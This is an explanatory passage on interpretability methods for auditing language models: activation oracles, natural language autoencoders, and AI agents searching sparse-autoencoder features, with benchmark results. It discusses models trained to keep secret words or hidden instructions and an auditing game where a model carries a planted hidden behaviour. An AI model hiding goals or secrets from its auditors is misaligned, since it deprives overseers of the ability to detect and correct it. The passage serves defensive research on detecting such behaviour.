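Other tools dispense with the list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, such as "Is the model hiding a secret word?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert a vector $v$ from the audited model at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. They rescale it to match the length of the oracle's own activity $h$ there:

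$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, using prompts that asked for the secrets directly. The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On the third task, identifying the user's gender, the oracle beat SAE-based methods, which had been the best earlier internal methods only on that task. A method that used only prompts still beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

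An oracle isn't restricted to concepts in a dictionary, but the question can suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may give a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10% in either direction.

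Their alternative doesn't use questions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activity vector $h$ into a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \big\rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The text has to carry enough information to rebuild the vector. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activity, although this objective doesn't require any particular statement in the text to be true.

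Many statements in the descriptions are false, and the descriptions sometimes quote passages that don't appear in the text the model was reading. Statements are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur over several tokens. By contrast, the activations of SAE features are calculated exactly, and errors usually come from the labels.

These descriptions gave researchers a useful clue about why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For a prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian several words before "vodka" appeared, and an SAE feature for Russia began firing at the same point. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Because the references to Russian came so early, the researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts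 translated into English with answers left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, which gave them a likely cause but not a complete account of the mechanism.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it, converting both versions into vectors, and steering the model with the difference. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the model's couplet about half the time. In another test, the instructions for Opus 4.6 rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Editing the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty made the model more likely to do as the user asked. Like steering with an SAE feature, these tests show whether changing something inside the model changes its behaviour. Without such a test, a description is only evidence of association.

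Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the auditing game, with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In earlier work, such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed if the SAE's training data lacked the planted documents. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the autoencoder only on general text.

Agents with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) could identify the root cause even without access to the model's training data, but the SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It turned up features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for errors in reward models. The omelette query in the original game therefore probably worked because the dictionary had learned the right feature from the planted documents. An auditor of a real model can't count on that, particularly if nobody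 knows what the hidden behaviour is.

The test didn't compare the two methods on equal terms, because the autoencoder's two parts began as copies of the audited model and already contained the planted knowledge. Developers could do the same with their own models, so the autoencoder's advantage is a real one. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual errors but not reward models in general. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, without the data from later training, they did well with search alone and the autoencoder added nothing.

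### AI agents that search for features

AI agents can also search a dictionary for features. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job advertisements, and asked them to find the best single feature for each among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and could see which features fired on them, how strongly, and where each ranked. They couldn't steer the model during the search, so the benchmark measures how well features chosen from their activations perform in a causal test.

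The researchers scored each chosen feature in three ways and compared it with an expert's choice. If $r_f$ is the feature's average place in the activation ranking on texts about the concept, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the average place of the expert's feature, then

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

A selectivity score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. For steering, a judge model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the output. Let $T_f$ be the average rating with the feature added, and $T_c$ the higher of the two averages for the unsteered model and for a random direction of the same length. The steering score is

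$$25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - T_c)$$

so a feature gets credit only for what it adds beyond both controls.

The best agent scored 92.9 on selectivity, close to the expert's 98.9. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert 57.8. Finding a feature that fired on the right texts was much easier than finding one that could make the model produce them. However, some of the expert's features came from public collections of steering presets, which accounts for part of the expert's lead in steering.

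The Portuguese task shows how far activation rank and steering can diverge:

| Feature chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.97 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0 |

Judging by its rank score, Sol's feature was on average about 49 times as far down the activation ranking as the expert's, yet it steered the model into Portuguese at least as well. Tan and colleagues tuned the steering strength for features that differed from the expert's but kept the expert's at a preset value, so the tuning may explain Sol's small lead. An auditor reading from the top of the list would have reached the expert's feature long before Sol's. Opus 5's feature ranked very low and had no steering effect, so a low rank wasn't a sign of hidden influence.

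Agents often went wrong by misreading their own measurements. Opus 5 chose its Portuguese feature although it had fired more strongly on an English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). On another task, the same agent was more careful and rejected a candidate feature for cats after finding that it fired even more strongly on "Copycat killer", which suggested that the feature detected the letters rather than the animal. Trying counterexamples like this takes little effort and would improve many of the labels that auditors rely on.

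All 20 tasks specified the concept in advance. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour usually starts with only a vague suspicion, as the teams in the auditing game did. The auditor has to work out which concept to look for before an agent can search for its feature.
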